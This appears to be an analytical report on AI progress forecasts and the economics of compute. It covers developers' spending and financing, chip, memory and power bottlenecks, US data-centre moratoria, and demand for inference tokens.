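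In Naam's comparison with work inside OpenAI, the horizon is 33 times shorter than the benchmarks imply, which puts it about five doublings behind. That would be a lag of about three years if the horizon doubles every seven months, and almost six if it doubles every 14. Models could pass a milestone on benchmarks well before 2028, and the whole slowdown could still come before they pass it in ordinary work.

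### Erdil's case for long timelines

In *The case for multi-decade AI timelines*, Erdil (2025) forecasts a more distant goal, the full automation of work that people can do remotely. Writing in April 2025 as a researcher at Epoch AI, he gave a median estimate of about 20 years and around a 30% chance that it would happen within ten.

Erdil prefers to extrapolate revenue, because no benchmark measures how close AI is to automating remote work. He estimates that remote work is worth about $20 trillion a year worldwide. If the revenue of Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, kept growing exponentially, it would reach that level in seven or eight years. He thinks this is too optimistic, since fast-growing industries usually slow down as they get larger. The revenue of internet companies doubled every year in the 1990s but, after inflation, has doubled at most twice since 2000. He expects AI's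 growth rate to fall by about 30% with each doubling of revenue, so each doubling would take about 1.4 times as long as the one before.

His other estimate starts from inference compute. AI systems still learn less from each example than people do, so he assumes that automating all remote work will at first take at least as much computation as the brains of the people who do it now. He estimates that a human brain performs 10¹⁵ FLOP per second. If chip prices keep falling at their current rate for 20 years and the world then spends $10 trillion a year on data centres, AI would have about 10²⁶ FLOP per second, roughly ten times the total for all human brains. The estimate for one brain is very rough, and a tenfold error would move the date by years.

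Erdil expects AI's advantage in cost and speed to shrink as it takes on work that people are naturally good at. Computers do arithmetic billions of times faster than people, but he estimates that agents were less than ten times faster at long research tasks. The analysis of METR's tasks found that agents cost about 3% as much as people, which is some evidence against his view, though those tasks are tidier than most remote jobs.

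OpenAI's later projections are compatible with either a fast or a slow version of his scenario. According to Stan, the company expects revenue to grow from about $36 billion in 2026 to $350 billion in 2030, or almost 1.8-fold a year. If that pace continued after 2030, OpenAI alone would reach $20 trillion around 2037, and the whole industry would get there sooner. With Erdil's slowdown, reaching that level would take much longer.

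He also thinks a software-only singularity is unlikely, because research is messy and hard to automate, progress needs experiments and data as well as thought, and many important improvements help only in large models. He finds a broader feedback loop plausible, in which AI automates much of the economy and the extra output pays for more chips, power and data. That loop can't begin until AI is doing a large share of the world's work, so it would not bring the automation of remote work much closer.

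Erdil put the chance of the software-only version within a decade at about 10%. His definition requires algorithmic progress to become ten times as fast for at least a few consecutive months while the stock of compute no more than doubles. Anthropic's speed-up is far from meeting this definition, since the company's models were improving only about twice as fast and its spending on compute was growing fourfold a year. But the speed-up is only weak evidence against a singularity, because a company could test the idea only by automating most of its research while its supply of chips stayed almost fixed, and neither OpenAI nor Anthropic has yet been in that position.

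## What AI companies spend on compute and how long spending can grow

OpenAI and Anthropic have so far been able to pay for several times more compute each year. According to You, Anthropic's spending has been growing fourfold a year and OpenAI's threefold, and Anthropic spent $433 million in all of 2023 and nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone. Anthropic's spending that quarter equals close to $40 billion a year, compared with the $50 billion that OpenAI plans to spend in 2026.

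Anthropic's latest increase in compute spending was far above its own trend. *Anthropic compute costs climb as Broadcom backstops a $63bn chip deal* (Dina, 2026) reports that compute took 48% of the company's revenue in the second quarter and 58% in the third, which implies that quarterly spending rose from about $5.6 billion to $9.9 billion. But Anthropic bought about half of the third quarter's compute under short-term contracts, which it said cost significantly more than its long-term ones. Some of the increase therefore came from higher prices rather than more compute.

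Cloud companies own virtually all the chips that OpenAI and Anthropic use (Epoch AI, *AI Chip Users Documentation*). Larger sums therefore appear in the cloud companies' capital spending, which covers buildings, chips and other lasting equipment. *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026) collects the forecasts for 2026 that the four biggest spenders gave in January and October.

| Company | January forecast ($ billion) | October forecast ($ billion) |
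|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 200 | 220 |
| Google | 175–185 | 195–205 |
| Meta | 115–135 | 135–145 |
| Microsoft | over 140 (Fitzgerald's estimate) | 170 |

The October forecasts for 2026 add up to $720–740 billion. For 2027, Amazon expects to spend "meaningfully more" and Google expects a significant increase. Fitzgerald thinks the four companies will probably reach $1 trillion, and Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) projected more than that. A trillion dollars would be about 37% more than in 2026, whereas their spending in the third quarter was 84% higher than a year earlier. So capital spending could set another record in 2027 even if its growth rate halves.

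Adding these sums to the developers' own spending would count some of the same spending twice. When Anthropic rents chips from Amazon, its rent and Amazon's capital spending pay for the same equipment. The cloud companies also build for many other customers, and Amazon's total includes spending outside its cloud business.

### Who pays

Anthropic now spends much less on compute relative to its revenue than it used to. In *Who Anthropic Pays, and Who Pays Anthropic*, Zinner (2026) writes that the company spent about twice its revenue on compute and infrastructure in the first half of 2025, and 55% of its revenue a year later. It still isn't reliably profitable. In *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*, Rijo (2026) reports that the company went from an operating profit of $974 million in the second quarter to a $567 million loss in the third. Anthropic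 attributed the loss mainly to the $5 billion of short-term compute and a $2 billion non-cash charge for matching donations.

Anthropic has raised $141 billion from shareholders and still has $131 billion, according to Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026). If its compute bill kept quadrupling every year, Anthropic could pay the whole bill from that reserve for about 15 months without using any revenue. Anthropic's *Form S-1* (2026), filed in October, registers the company's first sale of shares to the public, which would add to the reserve.

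Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) identifies nearly $50 billion of debt for equipment that Anthropic will rent. In the largest deal, a company set up for the purpose borrows $34.5 billion, buys Google-designed chips and leases them to Anthropic for five years, using the rent to repay the lenders. If Anthropic stops paying, Broadcom, which supplies the chips, will cover most of the possible losses on $30 billion of the debt. Lenders charge 5.75% interest on the largest portion of the Broadcom-backed debt and 8.5% on the unbacked debt. Part of the difference is because the backed debt is repaid first.

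The other $15.2 billion is for building five data centres, and Google is giving similar support. In October 2026, banks and the investment firm Blackstone agreed to fund another chip lease, worth $63 billion, with Broadcom again covering losses.

Cloud companies take a different risk by building before they know how much compute customers will want. They pass on part of this risk by requiring customers to make minimum payments. According to Zinner, Anthropic must spend at least $44.9 billion with Microsoft by 2033, about $114.5 billion with Google by 2033 and $110 billion with Amazon by 2036, whether or not it uses the capacity. The cloud companies have also made commitments to suppliers and landlords. 金融界's *五大科技巨头承诺未来数年数据中心等领域投入超3万亿美元* (2026) puts the future commitments of Alphabet (Google's parent), Meta, Microsoft, Amazon and Oracle at more than $3 trillion. Alphabet's commitments, over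 $1 trillion, are nearly eight times what they were a year earlier.

Several companies have more than one role in these deals. Google and Amazon rent compute to Anthropic and own shares in it, so some of their investment comes back to them as rent. Google has agreed to invest up to $20 billion more and Amazon up to $15 billion, subject to conditions. If demand for AI fell, they could lose rent, the value of their shares and money on the debts they support at the same time.

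### When outside money stops growing

A developer's spending on compute has two parts:

compute spending = share of revenue spent on compute × revenue + outside funding.

Outside funding can let spending grow faster than revenue, but only while that funding grows quickly. A hypothetical company spends 60% of its revenue on compute. Its revenue doubles every year, while investors and lenders add a constant $28 billion a year.

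| Year | From revenue ($ billion) | Outside funding ($ billion) | Total ($ billion) | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12 | 28 | 40 | |
| 1 | 24 | 28 | 52 | 1.3-fold |
| 2 | 48 | 28 | 76 | 1.5-fold |
| 3 | 96 | 28 | 124 | 1.6-fold |
| 4 | 192 | 28 | 220 | 1.8-fold |

Spending at first grows much more slowly than revenue, because most of the budget has stopped growing. Its growth then approaches twofold as revenue makes up more of the budget. The company could also spend a larger share of its revenue on compute, but that would be a one-time increase. Anthropic spends 58% of its revenue on compute, so it could raise that spending 1.7-fold before compute used up all its revenue. Spending that grows fourfold a year would increase by that much in less than five months.

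Revenue has so far grown fast enough to support the growth in compute spending. *An update on AI's most important number* (You and Bye, 2026) estimates that OpenAI and Anthropic's combined annualized revenue rose from $30 billion at the start of 2026 to $105 billion by August. The total is somewhat inflated because Anthropic counts the full price of sales made through cloud companies, while OpenAI counts only its share. Anthropic's revenue rose 47% between the second and third quarters, equivalent to 4.6-fold a year, which was still slightly faster than the long-run growth in compute spending.

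You and Bye calculate that if the revenue of the leading developers kept tripling every year, it would equal today's world economy in about six years. They don't offer this as a forecast, but it implies that spending paid for out of revenue must slow within a few years unless AI transforms the economy. Todd suggests that growth may slow sooner at Anthropic, whose revenue grew tenfold a year partly because it took market share from OpenAI. Now that Anthropic has caught up, it may grow only as fast as the industry.

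The cloud companies' spare cash is also shrinking. Fitzgerald reports that over twelve months the four largest had $62 billion left after running costs and capital spending, down from $209 billion a year earlier. In the third quarter, the figure was negative for Amazon, Google and Meta. They can still borrow, but their existing businesses no longer bring in enough to pay for much larger budgets.

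EconoTimes' *Anthropic's $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026) reports that $70.7 billion of these commitments falls due in the 12 months from October 2026. Fourfold growth would imply spending of about $100 billion in that period, so signed contracts already cover roughly 70% of that amount. Anthropic expects to incur $451.6 billion by the end of 2030, which leaves an average of about $117 billion a year from October 2027, when on the fourfold trend it would already be spending at a rate of $160 billion a year. To stay on the trend, it would have to sign many more contracts, as it has been doing.

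Anthropic might also want to get out of some of its compute agreements. Rubio-Licht (2026), in *Anthropic's spending exposes AI's profit problem*, quotes the company's warning that customers mostly pay for what they use and that long-term contracts don't cover much of its revenue. But Anthropic's own minimum payments run for years. Its agreements with SpaceXAI, worth up to $120.5 billion, are more flexible because, after early 2027, either side can cancel them with 90 days' notice.

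### Taking a larger share of the world's compute

A developer can get more compute because the world has more or because its own share rises:

growth of its compute = growth of world compute × growth of its share.

Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates how large those shares were at the end of 2025. OpenAI had disclosed that its data centres could draw 1.9 gigawatts of electricity, up from 0.6 a year earlier and 0.2 the year before that. Epoch AI converted this to about 1.7 million H100-equivalents, a unit based on Nvidia's H100 chip. The world had 12 to 16 million H100-equivalents in operation, so OpenAI used roughly 10% to 15% of the total.

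Anthropic probably had a little over 1 million. The five leading developers, including xAI and the AI laboratories of Google and Meta, probably used less than half of the world's AI compute. The rest went to smaller developers, cloud customers and uses such as choosing which posts people see on social media. The total for the five is uncertain because Google and Meta don't publish how they divide their chips among these uses.

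This left OpenAI and Anthropic a lot of compute to take over. In the spring of 2026, for instance, Anthropic increased its share of world compute by agreeing to rent all of Colossus 1, an existing data centre with about 300,000 H100-equivalents that belonged to its rival xAI.

Estimating how long this can last starts with converting dollars to compute. Chips have historically provided about 30% more compute per dollar each year. At that rate, threefold growth in OpenAI's spending gives 3.9-fold growth in compute, and fourfold growth in Anthropic's gives 5.2-fold. In 2026, however, the price of renting a given chip rose, by about 30% as of May according to Epoch AI. Dwarkesh writes in *Why compute might get 10x more expensive* that prices for immediate use rose more than 40% from their low in February. If the amount of compute a dollar buys stops growing, compute grows only as fast as spending,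 threefold for OpenAI and fourfold for Anthropic.

World AI compute is growing more slowly. *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* (You) finds that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months* (Emberson) finds that the total in use has grown faster, about 3.3-fold a year since 2022. But if sales keep growing at their present rate, growth of the total will fall towards 2.5-fold a year, because new chips soon outnumber old ones.

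Suppose OpenAI started 2026 with 11% of world compute and Anthropic with 6%, their spending stays on trend, and world compute grows 2.5-fold a year.

| End of year | Combined share if a dollar buys 30% more compute each year | Combined share if a dollar buys the same amount |
|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 17% | 17% |
| 2026 | 30% | 23% |
| 2027 | 53% | 31% |
| 2028 | 96% | 44% |
| 2029 | – | 62% |
| 2030 | – | 90% |

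The two companies would need almost all the world's AI compute by the end of 2028 in the first case, and about two years later in the second. If world compute grew 3.3-fold instead, the first case would look much like the second. In practice they would reach the limit sooner, because Google and Meta own about a third of the world's AI compute and want much of it for their own models.

Once their share stops rising, the two companies' compute can grow only as fast as the world's. By Whitfill and colleagues' formula, a drop from fourfold to 2.5-fold growth a year would make each doubling of the time horizon take about 50% longer. This slowdown would happen even if investors were willing to keep paying, unless the whole industry's compute grew faster. If compute per dollar rises 30% a year, fourfold annual growth in the world's supply would require spending to roughly triple each year. Starting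 from $1 trillion in 2027, spending would reach $3 trillion in 2028 and $9 trillion in 2029, close to a tenth of today's world economy. Epoch AI thinks such growth is possible only if AI dramatically speeds up economic growth, but it doesn't expect progress to stop. Even with flat spending, the stock of chips would keep growing for years.

### Longer projects and uncertain returns

In 2025 Epoch AI argued that uncertainty about returns would also slow growth. Nobody knows how much a thousand times more compute would earn, and a mistake on that scale would be ruinous, so investors would pay for perhaps ten times more and wait for the resulting models to reach customers before deciding on the next step. The wait gets longer as projects get bigger, because bigger projects need things that take longer to obtain.

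| What the developer needs | Investment | Time from plan to use |
|---|---|---|
| Rented chips | under $30 million | almost none |
| Its own chips | $30 million to $1 billion | about 6 months |
| A new data centre | $3 billion | 1–2 years |
| A very large data centre or power plant | $10–30 billion | 2–3 years |
| A major upgrade to a chip factory | $30 billion | 2 years |
| A new advanced chip factory | $300 billion | 4–5 years |

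Epoch AI's best guess was that each tenfold increase in compute takes about a year longer than the one before. If one takes three years, the next two would take four and five. Annual growth would then fall from 2.2-fold to 1.8-fold and then 1.6-fold, even if every increase succeeded. Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI had over $15 billion worth of compute, growing 2.2-fold a year. If that rate held, the company would have a trillion dollars' worth around 2030. If each tenfold increase took longer than the last, it would reach that level around 2035.

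The argument assumes that larger projects take longer and that investors wait for the results of one before they fund the next. Epoch AI recognised that both assumptions could be wrong. xAI had built the first stage of Colossus in 122 days, although such projects typically took one to two years. Developers could also apply for permits before they had the money, and better benchmarks might let investors judge the returns earlier. The extra wait might be as short as four months per tenfold increase.

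In 2026 investors mostly did not wait for new data centres to be finished before funding more compute. OpenAI's compute budget roughly tripled. Anthropic announced its $50 billion building programme in November 2025, when its revenue was below $9 billion a year, and lenders financed the five data centres before construction began. They could already see from Anthropic's sales on its existing chips that AI could earn money. Its annual revenue rate rose from $9 billion to a reported $65 billion in the first seven months of 2026. Epoch AI's 2025 argument overlooked this quicker source of evidence.

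Investors still proceeded in steps, but the steps were small and overlapped. The lenders behind the $34.5 billion chip lease release the money in about 16 stages as the equipment arrives. Amazon's further $15 billion comes in $5 billion installments as new capacity becomes available, and Google can hold back some of its funding if Anthropic misses revenue targets. Contracts like these let a developer plan a very large expansion without receiving all the money at the start, and let investors slow down quickly if revenue disappoints.

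Anthropic's caution about compute spending also ended up costing it money. In December 2025 its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that some rivals were taking too much risk, and in February 2026 he said Anthropic was spending somewhat less than some of them, as Kim recounts in *OpenAI Highlights Massive Compute Advantage Over Anthropic to Investors*. Investors seemed to approve, as Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026) reported in April that OpenAI's heavy spending had reduced demand for its shares. But demand for Anthropic's models then grew so fast that by the third quarter the company was renting half its compute at short notice and at higher prices.

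Epoch AI concluded in August that financing was unlikely to be the immediate limit on compute growth. The year's deals support that view for now, but they were all made during a boom. A year of disappointing revenue would be a much better test of lenders' willingness to lend.

The premise about longer projects has held up better. Anthropic is still waiting for the dedicated data centres that should replace its expensive short-term compute. Fitzgerald reports that Microsoft cut its 2026 forecast by $5 billion because other companies delivered capacity late. OpenAI and the Japanese investor SoftBank announced Stargate, a $500 billion building project, in early 2025. By mid-2026 it had made so little visible progress that Evans (2026) advised caution about SoftBank's next announcement.

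## Limits set by chips, electricity and permits

A company can turn money into compute only if it can get chips, a finished building to put them in and enough electricity to run them. In late 2026, several of these are in short supply. Shortages of memory and chip packaging limited chip production in 2025 and continue today. Electricity and building permits will probably matter more from about 2028, when companies will have finished most of the data centres now under construction.

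### Chips, memory and packaging

An AI chip combines parts from different production lines. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes about 90% of the world's advanced logic dies, the pieces of silicon that do the arithmetic. SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which holds a model's parameters and feeds them to the dies. TSMC then mounts the dies and memory in one package, using a process called CoWoS. Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips* (2026) explains that output can grow only as fast as the slowest of these steps.

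Memory and packaging were the main limits on AI chip production in 2025. Epoch AI estimates that chips designed by Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon used more than 90% of the world's HBM and CoWoS capacity, but only about 12% of its advanced logic. Epoch AI points out that these companies can get more logic dies by outbidding phone and PC makers. But they already buy nearly all the HBM and packaging, so getting more of those requires new production lines.

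TSMC's packaging capacity grew about 2.6-fold in 2024 and 1.9-fold in 2025, to between 65,000 and 75,000 wafers a month. The market for high-bandwidth memory (HBM) grew from $18 billion to $35 billion in 2025, though higher prices may explain some of the growth. A factory with spare capacity can fill an order within months, since TSMC makes the logic dies about 16 weeks before a finished chip ships and packages them about 8 weeks before. Without spare capacity, buyers wait about two years for a major factory upgrade or four to five years for a new advanced factory.

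Memory stayed scarce in 2026. Micron has sold all the high-bandwidth memory (HBM) it can make through the end of the year, according to eWeek's *AI Chip Bottlenecks Put Enterprise Plans Under Pressure*. The supply of logic chips has tightened too. In March, Chiam, Xie and Wang (2026) reported a shortage of wafers from N3, TSMC's 3-nanometre process. This shortage is compatible with AI's small share of advanced logic in 2025, 12%, because that figure covers everything from 3 to 5 nanometres, while newer AI chips such as Google's TPU v7 and AMD's MI350 all need 3-nanometre wafers.

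### How fast supply is growing

Even with these shortages, the total computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. Performance per chip has grown about 1.6-fold a year over the past decade. If that rate still holds, the number of chips sold is also growing about 1.6-fold a year. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* puts Broadcom's shipments of Google-designed chips at roughly 800,000 in the third quarter of 2026. That was about 65% more chips than in the second quarter, with twice the total compute.

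AI developers have gotten more speed from chips partly by using fewer bits for each number, but they have little room to go lower. Halving the bits roughly doubles a chip's speed, and developers have already gone from 32 bits to 8 or 4.

According to Epoch AI, the world's total AI compute has grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022, faster than sales. Much of the difference comes from 2023, when quarterly additions grew about sixfold, by Epoch AI's estimate, after the release of ChatGPT and GPT-4. The effect was still visible in its 2025 figures, with the total tripling while new installations grew 2.7-fold.

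Suppose the world had 10 units of AI compute at the start of 2025 and installed 20 more that year, tripling the total to 30. If new installations then grow 2.5-fold a year, the world adds 50 units in 2026 and 125 in 2027. The total grows 2.7-fold to 80 in 2026 and 2.6-fold to 205 in 2027, so its growth rate is already close to that of new installations.

Growth in sales may also be slowing, but Epoch AI has only some evidence of this, which is not statistically significant and may reflect a lull between generations of chips. Nvidia had not yet recorded any sales of its new Rubin chips in the quarter that ended in July.

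### Why inference capacity grows faster than raw compute

The world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while its capacity for 8-bit arithmetic grew 2.6-fold. The first figure comes from the Inference Performance Index, which counts memory and communication between chips as well as FLOP per second, according to Epoch AI's *AI chips*. On this measure, each unit of arithmetic capacity supports about 1.8 times as much agent work as it did a year earlier.

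Memory matters so much because the chip has to read all the parameters in use, plus a cache of intermediate results from the conversation so far, for every token it generates. Wing VC's *Why the Best GPU Doesn't Always Win* explains that a chip serving only a few users does one or two FLOP per byte it reads, although it is designed for two or three hundred. Most of its arithmetic capacity sits idle. Serving many users at once helps, because the chip can then read the parameters once to produce a token for each user, but every user's cache takes up memory.

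A hypothetical server runs a model with 100 billion parameters, which take up 100 gigabytes (GB). Each agent's cache takes another 2 GB. The server has 200 GB of memory, reads 10,000 GB a second and can do 2 × 10¹⁵ FLOP per second. It reads and calculates at the same time, so the slower of the two sets its speed.

| Server | Agents served at once | Reading time per token | Arithmetic time per token | Total tokens per second |
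|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 50 | 20 ms | 5 ms | 2,500 |
| 300 GB of memory | 100 | 30 ms | 10 ms | 3,300 |
| 300 GB, and twice the reading speed | 100 | 15 ms | 10 ms | 6,700 |

The last server produces 2.7 times as many tokens as the first with no increase in FLOP per second.

Agents build up long records as they work, and their caches fill the HBM. Serving software can raise output further by moving idle caches to cheaper memory and bringing them back when an agent resumes. SemiAnalysis, a chip-industry research firm, now tests inference hardware on coding agents' traffic instead of single questions and answers, partly because of this strain on memory. Companies can also match chips to jobs. Processing a long document takes a lot of arithmetic, while writing an answer depends mostly on memory speed, and *Heterogeneous Computing* (2026) finds that the best balance of the two varies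 widely between kinds of agent and model.

The gap between 4.6 and 2.6 may not last, because memory has lagged behind arithmetic over the longer run. Between Nvidia's A100 chip of 2020 and Rubin, low-precision arithmetic became at least 56 times as fast, while memory became only 11 times as fast. The past year's figures probably differ from this trend because newer systems connect more chips closely enough to share their memory, and because counting only 8-bit arithmetic leaves out gains from using 4 bits.

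Faster inference also speeds up the generation of attempts in RL, but it helps pre-training much less. Customers will take much of the extra capacity, because demand for tokens appears to be growing much faster than supply (Epoch AI, *Is a compute crunch coming?*, May 2026).

### Buildings and electricity

The largest data centres go from empty land to operation in under two years, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*. Since 2024, the record power capacity for a single site has doubled every ten months (2.3-fold a year) and the record compute has doubled every seven months (3.3-fold a year), so compute per watt at the largest sites has risen about 40% a year. Epoch AI also gives a figure of about 40% a year for individual chips, but it gives their doubling time as 2.7 years, which implies 29% a year.

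Energy efficiency is improving too slowly to offset the growth in compute. If new compute grows 2.5-fold a year and the electricity needed per unit of compute falls 1.4-fold, AI's demand for power grows about 1.8-fold a year. Epoch AI estimates that running every AI chip sold through 2025 would take about 30 gigawatts (GW), including 1.5 watts for cooling, networking and other equipment for every watt the chips use.

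The International Energy Agency (IEA), an intergovernmental organisation, expects much slower growth. Data centres of all kinds used about 485 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2025, according to the IEA's *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly*. The agency's November 2026 outlook projects about 1,000 terawatt-hours in 2030, as Kitson (2026) reports in *CO₂ emissions from data centres will rise by 70% by 2030*. Average power would therefore rise from 55 GW to 114 GW, or about 16% a year, compared with 17% growth in electricity use in 2025.

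The IEA identifies delays in grid connections and shortages of chip packaging, memory and power equipment as constraints on data centres. In places such as Texas and Northern Virginia, planned projects far exceed what the grid can now support, and the agency does not expect companies to build them all. Gas turbines, which some developers want for generating power on site, are also in short supply, according to the IEA's *Data centre electricity use surged in 2025*.

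The IEA's projections are hard to reconcile with compute continuing to grow at its recent pace. Earlier in 2026, the IEA projected that AI-focused data centres would triple their electricity use by 2030. With chips getting 40% more efficient each year, a tripling over five years allows compute to grow about 1.7-fold a year. Growth of 2.5-fold a year would require about 18 times as much electricity after five years. AI chips would then use well over 500 GW, more than the United States now uses on average.

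Growth will therefore almost certainly slow before 2030, but perhaps later than the IEA expects. Morales (2026) reports in *AI data center power demand will double by 2030* that the agency expects $4 trillion of spending on data centres. If that covers 2026 to 2030, it averages $800 billion a year, not much more than the $720–740 billion that Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft forecast for 2026 alone. The agency also lists 93 large AI sites with a combined planned capacity of around 50 GW. Running constantly at full power, they would use about 440 terawatt-hours a year, which is most of the increase in electricity use that the IEA projects for all data centres.

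### Moratoria and cancelled projects

Several American states have moved to stop or restrict new data centres. The fullest account is Huxiu's *当美国无法建设数据中心，会对AI产生怎样的冲击* (2026), an analysis by a commentator for the Chinese technology site GeekPark. It draws on press reports and industry trackers, so its figures are less reliable than those for chip sales.

By this account, Texas has gone furthest. In August its outgoing governor, Greg Abbott, froze grid connections and air permits for data centres until the end of the year, pending an audit. His elected successor, Gina Hinojosa, has promised to suspend all new approvals until the legislature passes protections for residents. The legislative session runs until May 2027. Georgia's incoming governor, Keisha Lance Bottoms, plans to halt new construction by executive order. In Ohio, Amy Acton has proposed a conditional pause that would require new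 projects to pay the full cost of their electricity and use old industrial land.

Developers cancelled at least 21 large data centre projects between July and 4 November 2026, compared with 23 in all of 2025. The rate rose from about two a month to about five. Local opposition was the main reason for 33 of the 69 large cancellations since 2024. Anthropic lists moratoria as a risk in its prospectus. OpenAI's executives reportedly met on 4 November to discuss whether to revise their expectations for data centre capacity in 2027, but did not reach a decision.

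Sites meant for the period after 2027 are the most exposed. OpenAI's 1.2 GW site in Abilene, Texas, was nearly complete by September, but the company dropped a planned expansion next to it. Most of the other American sites in its Stargate programme are in Texas, New Mexico and Ohio. In March, New Mexico's state land office rejected a gas pipeline for one of them, a 2.45 GW project in the state. Meta's planned 5 GW site is in Louisiana, which has no such pause.

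The states whose new governors have promised a pause hold 158.6 GW of planned capacity, about 41% of the national total. The pauses would stop less than this, because some are only promises, Ohio's would allow projects that meet certain conditions, and many of the plans are speculative. In Texas, large users have applied for about 474 GW of grid connections, roughly five times the grid's peak load.

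### Spreading the work over many sites

The pauses mostly target sites that use hundreds of megawatts, so companies could try to divide their work among smaller ones. This is easiest for inference, because each customer's request is separate and a site needs only enough chips to hold one copy of the model. An extra 50 milliseconds of network delay also hardly matters when an agent works for an hour.

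Pre-training is much harder to divide, because all the chips adjust the same parameters and must combine their changes after every batch. Suppose a model has a trillion parameters, which take up a terabyte, and two sites share a link that carries 100 gigabits a second. Sending one full set of changes would take 80 seconds. If each batch took 10 seconds to process, the chips would spend most of their time waiting.

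DiLoCo, a method from Google, lets each site work through many batches before the sites combine their changes. If they combined them every 500 batches, the 80-second transfer would add less than 2% to the training time. Google has trained Gemini models across several sites, and Microsoft has linked data centres in Wisconsin and Georgia. But DiLoCo's developers say that for now it can only supplement very large clusters, and a 2026 simulation found that chips wait much longer for data when sites are tens or hundreds of kilometres apart.

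RL falls between pre-training and inference, because the attempts can come from a slightly outdated copy of the model, as they did in Reflection's run. A company could generate them at distant sites, send those sites new parameters every few minutes, and update the model at only one site. A shortage of very large sites would therefore restrict pre-training most, and could push companies towards RL and inference. Dividing the work among sites would not relieve an overall shortage of electricity.

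### What a national freeze would do

Huxiu's commentator also estimates the effect of an extreme case in which no US data centre still at the planning stage is ever built. The commentator assumes that companies finish everything under construction on time, chips remain available and no projects move abroad.

American data centres now use about 60 GW, and trackers estimate that between 57 and 90 GW more is under construction. That would limit the total to roughly 120 to 150 GW around 2028, or 2 to 2.5 times today's level.

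That date is plausible. If AI's demand for power grows 1.8-fold a year from 30 GW at the end of 2025, it will reach about 96 GW by the end of 2027 and 170 GW by the end of 2028. Since 2022, 72% of the world's AI compute has gone to the United States. At that share, the country would need about 47 GW of new capacity for AI by the end of 2027 and 100 GW by the end of 2028. Projects now under construction would cover the first figure but not the second, even if all of them served AI.

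The commentator then estimates how fast effective compute would grow:

- before the freeze, 4- to 5-fold growth in training compute × 3-fold better methods = 12- to 15-fold a year
- after the freeze, 2-fold more compute per watt × 3-fold better methods = 6-fold a year

He describes this as a fall to between 40% and 50% of the old rate. The multiplication is right, but the comparison exaggerates the slowdown. The pace of progress depends on the logarithms of these figures, and ln 6 is 66% of ln 15 and 72% of ln 12.

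Two other assumptions make the estimate too optimistic. The first is a twofold gain in compute per watt, calculated by dividing the growth of training compute by the growth of training power. Part of that gain comes from longer training runs, which use more compute at the same power but can't keep lengthening indefinitely. The trends for chips and for the largest sites both suggest a gain of about 1.4-fold. The second is that methods would keep improving threefold a year even though compute for experiments would be growing more slowly. In the model by Whitfill and colleagues, progress in methods slows in proportion to the slowdown in compute growth.

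The table shows the pace of progress after a freeze as a share of the pace before it.

| Growth in compute per watt | Methods still improve 3-fold a year | Methods slow down with compute |
|---|---|---|
| 2-fold a year | 66–72% | 43–50% |
| 1.4-fold a year | 53–58% | 21–24% |

The range is wide mainly because nobody knows how much improvements in methods depend on more compute. If AI researchers can keep improving methods without many more chips, a freeze would slow progress by a third to a half. If they can't, it could slow progress by more than three quarters.

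All four cases may still be too pessimistic about the leading developers, at least for several years, because the largest training run could keep growing even if total power were frozen. The biggest runs now use somewhat more than 100 MW, and on Epoch AI's trend they would reach 4 to 16 GW by 2030. That would be 3% to 13% of the frozen total, so there would be enough power, but a company would have to take it from other uses and probably combine several sites.

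Inference would also be less affected than training. CoreWeave, a cloud company that rents out Nvidia chips, found that Rubin systems produce ten times as many tokens per megawatt as an earlier generation when running one of DeepSeek's models at the same speed. Operators could greatly raise their output by replacing old chips in existing buildings, if they could get enough new ones and adapt the cooling. Developers could also build in other countries, an option the commentator's calculation leaves out.

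## Dividing compute between customers, training and research

When chips and power are scarce, a developer that wants more compute for one purpose has to take it from another. Serving customers earns revenue immediately, while training and research earn nothing at first but make later models better. Anthropic spent $8.9 billion on compute in the first half of 2026. Most of it went to research and development (R&D) and less than a third to serving customers, according to *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (Downing, 2026).

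By Zinner's figures, compute and infrastructure cost Anthropic 55% of its revenue in those months. Serving customers therefore cost at most about 18 cents of each dollar of revenue, so each dollar of compute spent on it brought in more than five dollars. Moving chips from research to customers would earn that average return only if customers wanted to buy much more at the same price, and they want the product because earlier research made the models good. Cutting research raises this year's profit but risks losing customers to a better model next year.

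Reasoning models make the choice harder because each answer takes more compute. Suppose a company uses 30 of its 100 units of compute to serve customers and 70 for R&D. If answers become three times as long and the number of requests stays the same, serving customers takes 90 units and leaves 10 for R&D. A company that charges by the token earns more from the longer answers and can rent more chips if any are available. A company that sells subscriptions at a fixed monthly price has to limit use, raise the price or cut R&D.

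### Demand for tokens and rationing

In May 2026 Epoch AI estimated that demand for tokens was growing about tenfold a year, while the world's capacity to produce them was growing 3.4-fold. To estimate capacity, it modelled how fast all of Nvidia's GB200 and GB300 chips, about 40% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, could run Kimi K2.6. Kimi K2.6 is an open model with a trillion parameters and an ECI score close to GPT-5's. Epoch AI then used 111 published test runs to correct for real-world inefficiency, which lowered its estimate of each server's output by about a third.

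The answer depends heavily on how much text the model reads before it writes. In each row of the table, the model writes 1,000 tokens per request.

| Tokens read per request | Typical use | World capacity (output tokens per second) |
|---|---|---|
| 8,000 | General questions | 20 billion |
| 25,000 | Coding agents | 6 billion |
| 128,000 | Long agent sessions | 500 million |

Demand is harder to estimate. Google was processing about 1.2 billion tokens a second across its products, and the research group Exponential View estimated the total for all providers at about 5 billion. Both had grown roughly tenfold in a year. These totals probably include input tokens, which far outnumber the tokens that models generate.

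Epoch AI also estimated how many tokens software engineers might use. About 14 million of them use AI every day. If they all used it as much as Meta's staff do, or as much as Apple allows some of its engineers to, they would need between 200 million and 4 billion output tokens a second.

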